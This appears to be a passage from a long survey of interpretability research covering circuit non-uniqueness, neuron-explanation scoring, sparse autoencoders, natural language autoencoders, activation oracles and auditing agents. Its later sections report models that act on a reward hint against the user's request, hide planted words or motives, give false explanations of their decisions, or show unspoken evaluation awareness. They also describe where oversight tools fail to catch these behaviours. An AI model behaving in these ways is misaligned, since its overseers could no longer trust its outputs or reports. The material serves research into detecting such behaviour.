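Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can act as a lookup table. It identifies each input from its activation and, after a swap, supplies an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

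In practice, the maps did more than the theorem guarantees. Sutter and colleagues trained them on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest models had learned IOI, but the maps could align the algorithm with all of them, and the match was perfect for untrained models.

Linear maps were much less prone to false matches. In the 410-million-weight model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, roughly following the model's own ability. This makes them look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they could not support that intuition with an argument. Allowing only linear maps assumes that the model stores information linearly, which is disputed. Testing on held-out inputs is a more neutral check. The complex maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training, as a lookup table would.

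### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for two that both pass causal tests. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a pair that had perfect accuracy on IOI but shared only 4.1% of their connections. The model might have two mechanisms, or the two sets of connections might give access to the same one. Overlap alone can't distinguish these cases, and it can also make circuits look more alike than they are. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), two discovery methods both found circuits that shared many components with earlier, hand-checked ones, but one method's circuits were less faithful.

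*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits do the same job. The researchers had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, continue a repeated sequence of random words. They used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands (fairly rare to very common) and one mixed. They ran the same discovery algorithm three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

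Circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their connections, depending on the model. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band shared only slightly more, 38–79%, so much of the variation came from the search itself. Low-frequency circuits were also larger in most models. Someone looking only at the diagrams could have concluded that the models process rare words differently.

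The researchers then started from the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the additions were specialized, they should have helped mainly with the words for which the algorithm had found them. The researchers measured this with a ratio:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

A value near 1 means the connections help everywhere. The averages ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequency bands also did little harm. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

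Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Mahale examined whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model, varying seven choices, including the discovery method, the ablation and the score. All the options came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers performed the task and how many components were involved.

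Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior to many components in early layers, and the next most common to a few in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Size explained much of the disagreement, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time. The figure for random circuits was 38.2%, so the discovered circuits did contain some information.

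Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same sentences. They agreed on 60.3% of verdicts, but circuits with the same accuracy would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.015, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59.7% agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

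### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies used different tasks and models, and they also varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the words and kept the discovery method, ablation and pruning threshold the same within each model. Mahale changed nearly everything, including the ablation. Since the ablation partly defines the task, many of Mahale's pairs consist of circuits selected for somewhat different tasks.

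The circuits also differed in quality. In the Pythia models above 70 million weights, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. If that is little better than guessing between two names, there's no reason to expect those circuits to fail on the same sentences. But poor circuits can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

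Whether two circuits make the same errors may be a poor test of whether they share a mechanism. GPT-2 Small almost always prefers the right name, so when an accurate circuit fails, the ablation has probably caused the error. Two circuits could use the same mechanism but fail on different sentences because their ablated parts received different replacement activations. The Pythia study's transfer tests and activation swaps are more direct checks of the mechanism. Applying them to Mahale's most accurate circuits would help show whether the studies really conflict.

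For now, both results can be true, because one method used consistently may keep finding versions of the same mechanism, while analysts who choose different methods describe the model in contradictory ways.

### Testing every subset of a neuron group

Yavuz studied a smaller kind of non-uniqueness. In the essay that started the 2026 dispute about neurons, Cammarata described 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B related to *The Lion King*. When those neurons were removed, the model answered "Simba" to a riddle whose answer was "Scar". This shows that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no other neurons would work.

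To investigate such effects, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and gave them the activations they have on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba", the answer to that first step. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so a program could test every subset.

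| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 never flipped an answer. In many cases, though, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so.

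This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had two complete mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so whether a subset flipped the answer depended on the size of the right answer's lead. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers that lead by 0.6 logits. If the lead is 2 logits, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three separate subsets that work. If the lead is 4, it takes seven neurons, and any two subsets of seven must overlap, so the mechanism looks unique even though each neuron has the same effect as before.

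The data fit this account. Separate subsets worked for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model's lead was below 4 and for 4 of the 13 on which it was higher. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. The experiment was also limited to 12 preselected neurons per question, so it can't show whether others would have worked.

### Which uses of an explanation survive

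Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, on which an explanation has to be useful for predicting or controlling a model but doesn't have to be unique. On this view, having several explanations does no harm if they make the same predictions. This justifies uses in which people can check the result directly. For example, an engineer who wants to change an answer from "Scar" to "Simba" needs only one group of neurons that works, even if another would work too.

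The reply is weaker when people want to know what a model will do in a new situation, because explanations that make the same predictions on the tested inputs may differ on others. The pronoun circuits, for example, stopped matching the full model when the two people had the same gender. The reply also doesn't help Mahale's regulator, who asks how the system works and gets an answer that depends on the analyst's settings.

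Another reply is that the model really is redundant. The backup name movers in IOI take over when the main ones are removed, so a complete explanation should include both. On this view, a general claim about a mechanism, such as that a model continues a repeated sequence by finding the earlier copy, can still be true even if the list of connections changes from one run to the next. Redundancy also means that anyone who wants to remove a behavior has to disable every route to it.

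But redundancy has to be shown. If a model has two routes to a behavior, the behavior should survive the removal of either one and disappear when both are removed. Redundancy also wouldn't justify calling any one connection necessary. It can't reconcile two interpretations of the same neurons, as in the XOR example, or account for a circuit that does something the full model never did.

Researchers therefore need stricter tests before claiming to have found the real mechanism. Some follow from the failures above, such as trying new names, on which Sutter and colleagues' maps failed, or giving neurons values from similar questions, which made Yavuz's capital-city neurons look unimportant. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* proposes ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts outside a circuit. When all of those parts are removed at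 once, a circuit search can leave out important ones whose effects happen to cancel. An adversary with too much freedom could make a faithful circuit fail by exploiting noise, so the commenter would make it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs. *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* offers statistical tests that, unlike Wang and colleagues' completeness test, don't require a search through possible circuits.

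Stricter tests give a wrong explanation more chances to fail, which is useful when people want to rely on an explanation outside the tested cases. But they can't show that every other explanation has been ruled out. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections in Mahale's analysis, too many for anyone to check every subset as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR. If a safety argument depends on the model having no other way to produce a behavior, it needs evidence about the unchecked subsets as well as a circuit that passes the tests.

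## Do automatic scores for written explanations track what the model computes?

Causal tests show which parts of a model matter, but they don't check whether a written explanation of what a part does is correct. For a neuron or an SAE feature, the explanation is usually a short phrase such as "fires on legal text", where "fires" means that the unit's activation is high or, in some uses, anything above zero. A single SAE dictionary can need tens of thousands of explanations, so language models write them and programs score them. Most scores measure how well an explanation predicts when the unit fires.

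### From simulation to detection

In 2023, OpenAI researchers proposed a score based on simulation. A language model receives the explanation of a neuron and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a text. If aᵢ is the real activation at token i and sᵢ is the simulated one, the score is their correlation:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

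Simulation, which predicts a number for every token, takes a lot of compute, and two less demanding tests from 2024 have largely replaced it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In detection, a model reads the explanation and picks out the excerpts in which the unit fires. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each excerpt, and the model judges whether the unit fires on those tokens. Suppose a unit fires only on the word "hereby". The explanation "Fires on legal text" could do well on detection, because the word appears mostly in legal excerpts, but in fuzzing it wouldn't help the model choose between "hereby" and the words around it.

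### How a poor explanation can score 95%

Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens. The explanation predicts that it will fire on 1,000 tokens, including all 100 of the right ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on tokens where the unit fires and tokens where it doesn't:

½ × (100/100 + 9,000/9,900) ≈ 95%

Yet 900 of the 1,000 predicted firings are wrong. These errors barely affect the score because they are a small share of the 9,900 tokens on which the unit is silent. Ordinary accuracy is no better a guide, since this explanation gets 91% and "never fires" would get 99%.

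The choice of examples can further hide the problem. Because most units fire rarely, researchers often add extra examples of firing to the test. Suppose they use 50 tokens on which this unit fires and 50 on which it doesn't. The explanation then predicts all 50 firings and, on average, about 4.5 false ones. In the table, each activation and prediction is a yes or a no. "Overlap" is the number of correctly predicted firings divided by the number of tokens on which the unit fires or is predicted to fire.

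| Measure | All 10,000 tokens | 50 firing, 50 silent |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of predicted firings that are wrong | 90% | 8% |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Overlap | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for such failures. They randomly deleted half of an explanation's correct predictions to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, and added wrong predictions to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed, including correlation and overlap. But correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of the strongest activations and random examples, which is how the 2023 OpenAI method sampled its texts. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Heap and colleagues use to report fuzzing results, also failed. For yes-or-no predictions, AUC equals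 balanced accuracy.

Testing an explanation only on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly is even worse. In a common version, people judge whether the explanation fits those inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, the share of the unit's activations that the explanation covers. They imagine a unit that fires on pets and a test set with two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet" because the raters never see the bear, monkey and flamingo, which don't activate the unit. The overlap score is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

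The raters also miss weaker firings, which can have a different cause. If a unit's 20 strongest firings come from contracts and its other 80 from recipes, the raters will approve "fires on legal text" even though the unit mostly fires on recipes.

An explanation that predicts every time a unit fires still leaves out what the unit does to the model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues limit their framework to explanations of what activates a unit, and treat explanations of its effects as a separate kind. If a score uses only activations, an explanation of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron gets no credit for naming the word the neuron promotes. Another unit might fire reliably on legal text without affecting later layers. Researchers have to ablate or steer a unit to find out what it causes.

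### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

One way to check a score is to apply it to a model with no learned computation to explain. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then explained 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the fuzzing scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the model's input with fresh noise at every token.

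The likely reason is that random networks still treat each word consistently. In one network that had not yet begun training, a feature fired on the word "papers", and the explanation correctly described a word for written documents. The explanation was accurate, but training had nothing to do with what it described. To measure how specific the features were, Heap and colleagues computed p(t), the share of a feature's activation that fell on token t, and its entropy:

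H = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks and tended to stay lower in random ones. Only the trained networks had features with both high entropy and good explanations.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. But an average score can hide the difference.

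Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version, and let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start in another. Their baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of causal edits, compared with 0.72.

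The baseline SAE that came closest on interpretability was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with something learned in training. The rest of the SAE trained normally. The result therefore shows that SAEs can score well with heavily restricted features, but it doesn't show that those features contain nothing learned.

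The experiment with artificial data is clearer because its activations were built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations.

Some scores pass such controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Only one existing score and the paper's own scores, which match features to labelled concepts, clearly separated the trained SAEs from these two controls. People have to label the concepts before matching, so a feature for a concept they didn't think of can't get credit.

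### Testing findings against explicit alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI. Besides the work of Heap and colleagues, it cites studies in which probes, circuit searches and causal abstraction produced explanations for random networks.

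The paper proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a specific alternative, such as that an untrained network would give the same result. Researchers run the whole analysis on B comparison networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of comparison networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are just enough to get below that threshold if none matches, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

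The paper tries this on probes, using 100 randomized networks for each test. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model, much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A third probe predicted the coordinates of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The model's input embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% after passing through randomized layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the randomized layers, so they seem to add something.

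The other layers may still contain the information despite these results. A word's embedding already reveals much about its part of speech, and much of this information remains after random layers. The comparison with random layers measures how much the trained layers add. Shuffling the labels instead tests whether a probe is fitting noise, and randomizing one block of layers tests whether that block matters.

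*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. Two incompatible explanations of a trained model could both beat a random network, just as several circuits passed the same causal tests.

### Natural language autoencoders

An explanation such as "fires on legal text" describes one unit across many texts. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool from May 2026 that found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, describes the whole activation at a single token. Its two language models are a verbalizer, which turns the activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor, which turns the text alone back into an activation R(z). Training rewards the pair only for making R(z) close to h, apart from a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance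 explained:

FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − R(z)‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the team first trained both models on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the passages leading up to each token. Without this warm start, some early runs produced garbled text while their FVE rose.

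The texts became more informative as training continued. The team built five tests around information that the activations should contain, and scores improved for all three Claude models studied. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one test. The team also checked whether the wording carried information that a human reader couldn't see, by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points or translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly.

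The texts also contain many false statements. One named a particular Korean chronicle, but the passage only discussed Korean historical records and didn't mention that source. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up study from summer 2026, reports that Opus 4.6's claims about the theme of a passage were right 64% of the time, those about names and other entities 28%, and those about details 24%. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

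Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim is true. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to use for judging a single claim. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. But both findings concern claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it, and no such check exists for claims about what the model is "thinking."

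The team looked for independent evidence to check the NLA's texts. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's texts kept referring to a Russian-speaking user before anything in the prompt suggested one. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the changes into steering directions. In one case, a system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering with that change made the model give odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used, because the edit changed the reason and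 didn't mention the desired answer. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Evaluation awareness was harder to check, since nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. The team changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They found signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never mentioned a test, compared with 4% of ordinary coding transcripts. On all 11 evaluations they rewrote to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same. These results support comparisons between conditions but don't show how often the model believes it is being tested. On one evaluation, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the researchers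 had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

The follow-up study directly tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions by training two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude was told to make false. Claude later judged whether the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were true of the passage.

| | Normal start | False start |
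|---|---|---|
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims afterward | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, even though its summaries got nearly everything wrong. Optimizing reconstruction also made the normal NLA less truthful. False summaries could still support good reconstruction partly because they usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, reached 0.67. False claims might also vary with the passage in a pattern the reconstructor can learn. Anthropic's paraphrasing tests wouldn't reveal this pattern, because a paraphrase of a false claim keeps its meaning.

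This study used a small model and dataset, and even its normal NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's. But Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE (0.61), so FVE is a poor guide to which NLA is more truthful.

In another experiment, the researchers added to every starting summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed it within 100 steps, probably because a sentence that is the same in every summary can't help the reconstructor distinguish activations. Training removes a stray opinion of Claude's, which is reassuring, but it could also remove a true statement that applied equally to every activation, because that would be just as useless for reconstruction.

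### Activation oracles and shared quirks

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a related tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers often test oracles on models with a planted secret, such as a word the model's outputs hint at but never include. The original oracle recovered 21% of such words, according to MINT Research, while the best other interpretability method recovered 4%.

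An oracle can answer correctly without learning much about the model's computation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many apparent successes come from "text inversion", in which the oracle infers the nearby text from the activation and paraphrases it. The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. On three tasks where text inversion couldn't help, oracles were at or near chance. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, the oracle gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was. *Building better activation oracles* adds that some answers are too vague to disprove.

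Tests with planted secrets also tend to give the oracle an advantage. Researchers usually train it from a clean model and then use it on a version to which they have added a quirk. In a real audit, there may be no clean version. In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, tested oracles that started from a model with the quirk. They used small models fixated on either Italian food or military submarines, with seven variants of each. The prompts had nothing to do with either subject. Another language model read the oracle's answers and tried to identify the quirk. MINT Research read these approximate detection rates off the post's charts:

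| Oracle's starting model | Italian-food models | Submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Italian food | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Submarines | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Each oracle did badly on the quirk it shared but could detect the other one. In these tests, the oracle received the audited model's activations minus those of the oracle's own starting model. If both models have the quirk, subtraction can remove much of it, which may explain part of the drop. But the shared quirk was also the hardest to detect from unsubtracted activations, where detection rates were lower for every oracle.

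A second experiment used no subtraction and tested 20 models that each hid a different word. When the prompts asked for hints, an oracle from the clean model recovered 38.8% of the words, while oracles that started from the model they were auditing recovered 21.6%. When the prompts pressed the model for the word itself, the figures were 10.0% and 3.1%. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes a similar failure and reports that the hidden word was present.

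Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation based on splitting each activation into two parts:

h(x) = c + d(x)

Here c is the same for every prompt x, while d(x) changes with the prompt's content. The oracle's training questions are about the content, so it learns to ignore c. It also learns to ignore a quirk that is present throughout training if no answer ever mentions it. The researchers offer this as an intuition, and they studied a worst case, in which the starting model already showed the quirk fully. An oracle trained on an early checkpoint might still work on a later one. But if a behavior arises gradually or during the first stage of training, an early enough checkpoint may be hard to find. They recommend reporting how well an oracle does on the model it started from.

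An NLA also starts as a copy of the model it explains, but it can sometimes describe a quirk the two share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA from a model with a planted hidden motive, and its descriptions still referred to the motive. One possible reason is that the motive was more active on some prompts than on others, so mentioning it improved reconstruction. If a trait were equally strong at every token, mentioning it would not help in this way.

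## Can usefulness on practical tasks stand in for understanding?

It is hard to check whether an activation oracle's answers are true, but researchers can check whether an agent does better work with the oracle than without it. Some researchers want to judge all interpretability methods this way. They would choose a task with a measurable result, such as finding a behavior that someone has hidden in a model, and calculate

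uplift = result with the method − best result from methods that ignore the model's internals

The comparison is important because people can already learn a lot about a model by reading its output or asking it questions.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind researchers measure progress with practical tasks, which they call proxy tasks. Before adopting one, they ask whether success on it would really convince them that they were closer to their goal. They came to rely on these tasks after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They succeeded but couldn't say what a lower error meant for anything they wanted to do with an SAE.

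Practical tasks taught them more. For example, a simple probe estimates the probability that an activation h belongs to some category, such as a harmful request:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training on labelled examples sets w and b, and σ is a standard function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An SAE probe uses a few of the SAE's feature strengths in place of h. SAE probes mostly did not cope better with new kinds of text, though the team had expected them to, since a classifier built from recognizable concepts should be more robust. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means making a model lose particular knowledge. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, SAEs did not beat ordinary steering.

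The comparison with probes covers only one use of SAEs. To train a probe, researchers must already have named a concept and collected examples of it, so the comparison doesn't measure whether SAEs can reveal concepts nobody was looking for. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for discovery. For example, researchers have used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead.

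Later work also found little benefit from SAEs when the task was to predict a model's decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by randomly generated rules. Each rule depended on one to four of the ten fields in the input, such as a risk estimate or whether logging was on. Some copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false explanations based on other fields, and the rest had no training in explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict 90 others.

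When the models' explanations were truthful, asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanations weren't truthful, gradient methods, which estimate how much each field affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, probably because their outputs mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input, while the gradient scores reflected which fields affected the decision. The study used existing SAEs made for the original model, so the SAEs may have missed what the extra training added.

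### A reward for automated interpretability

If researchers can measure usefulness, agents can try to maximize it. A 2025 proposal describes how AI systems could develop new interpretability methods this way. It counts any method as interpretability if it uses a model's internals and improves on methods that don't. A candidate method I first analyzes the model without knowing the tasks and stores the result v, much as researchers train an SAE once and then reuse it. Its reward is its average usefulness over a collection of tasks T:

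R = E_{t∼T} [ R_t ( E_{x∼t} [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

Here E means an average, t is a task, x is an input for that task, and R_t is the task's scoring rule.

One suggested task is to predict which of several training examples would improve the model most. Another is to estimate how well the model could perform with the best possible prompt. Researchers can find the answers by brute force, for example by training on each example in turn. This takes a lot of compute, but they need to do it only once per task and can then use the answers to score any number of methods. According to the proposal, about 25 tasks should be enough.

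One agent develops methods on some of the tasks, and a second agent applies them to tasks the first has never seen. This discourages the first agent from building a separate probe for each known task, because those probes would be little use on the unseen ones. But the program keeps whichever method does best on the unseen tasks and also trains the first agent on those scores, so after many rounds the methods could start to fit those tasks too. The proposal therefore calls for a third set of tasks that can serve as a final test.

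The second agent could probably solve many of the unseen tasks without any help, given enough computing power. The reward therefore also gives credit for saved computation. In a simple version, with a weight c that the researchers choose,

R_t = gain in accuracy + c × computation saved

Suppose the agent gets 80% of the answers right with or without the method, but needs 200 units of computation with it and 1,000 without it. The reward then comes entirely from the 800 units saved. The initial analysis of the model doesn't count against the method. If c is too large, a fast method that makes more mistakes could earn a higher reward, and the author concedes that finding the right balance by experiment might take too many resources.

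The proposal rules out LLM judges as targets because the methods would learn the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This excludes searching for situations that would make a model behave badly, a task that matters a great deal for safety. That task requires judging what counts as bad behavior, which a program can't reliably do.

Even if the plan produces methods far better than those people have developed, the author doubts that they would amount to full understanding:

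| Possible outcome | Author's probability |
|---|---|
| Full decompilation of the network into understandable parts | 5% |
| General parts, such as circuits or features, that account for much of its performance | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific tools that offer no systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods that work only with inputs and outputs and beat interpretability | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

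As a personal guess, the author gives a 40% chance to the two outcomes in which agents earn high rewards without providing systematic insight. The author thinks surprise accounting, or a reward for short descriptions, could prevent both. Researchers would then have to decide what those criteria leave open, such as what to expect of an unexplained model.

Zhong and colleagues have tried a small search of this kind. They used an automated system to look for better methods on their benchmark, and in 78 experiments over about 25 hours it found only modest improvements over the gradient methods. The search covered one kind of task, so a longer search with more varied tasks might do better.

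### Two measures of the right feature

A team that wants to score usefulness must also decide what a method should be useful for. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding SAE features for 20 concepts, including Portuguese, cats and clinical symptoms. For each concept, an agent wrote its own test texts, saw which features responded to them, and picked one of the 131,072 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model. The researchers compared this choice with a reference feature selected by experts.

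The benchmark's selectivity score measures whether a feature responds to its concept and little else:

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

AUROC is the probability that a random text expressing the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random control text. The controls include near misses, such as English texts about the Portuguese language. The steering score measures whether steering with the feature makes the model express the concept. GPT-4o rates the output from 0 to 4, and the score is

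steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

where T_f is the average rating with steering, T_base is the rating without it, and T_random is the rating when the researchers add a random direction of the same size.

| | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.11 | 31.47 |

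Kimi K3 had the highest selectivity of the ten agents, corresponding to an AUROC of about 0.96, close to the experts' 0.99. Grok 4.6 had the highest steering score, but steering with its features raised the concept rating by only about 1.3 points out of 4, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features.

The gap in steering doesn't show that agents are bad at finding features that steer. They could measure activations during their search but could not test steering, which was half of what mattered. Some of the reference features also came from public steering presets, which gave the experts an advantage. Agents did sometimes misread the evidence they had. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that had responded more strongly to its own English control text (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81), and the feature had no steering effect.

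But the results do show that a selective feature may not steer well, and that a less selective one may steer better. For real estate, Kimi K3 accepted a feature that also responded to some advertisements for other things, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected it for a more selective one. Kimi's feature steered better, although the share of garbled or repetitive output rose from 32.5% to 52.5%. The steering score doesn't penalize such output.

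A third score measures how strongly a feature responds compared with the others in the dictionary. On Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature with perfect selectivity and a steering score of 88.8, slightly above the reference feature's 85.0. But it responded so weakly that its average rank was about 49 times as far down the list as the reference feature's. An engineer who wants the model to write Portuguese could reasonably choose Sol's feature, while a researcher looking for the model's most prominent representation of Portuguese would choose the reference. Tan and colleagues average all three scores, but we can't use that average to decide which choice is right.

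### Do the tools help auditing agents?

Researchers often test these tools in auditing games, in which an agent looks for a behavior that the researchers planted in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a game to measure the gains they report for NLAs. Agents in earlier work had needed to see the training data that made the model misaligned, but their agents could succeed without it. In other games, such as *AuditBench* (2026), agents get the output of activation oracles or the logit lens on a fixed set of prompts.

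A planted behavior may be easier to find than a natural one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that success with interpretability tools depends strongly on how researchers trained the behavior into the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the tools on behaviors that nobody had planted.

They had an agent look for odd responses to real user prompts and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9. The result is between 2 and 11, but the model usually gave the maximum as 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had probably misled the model.

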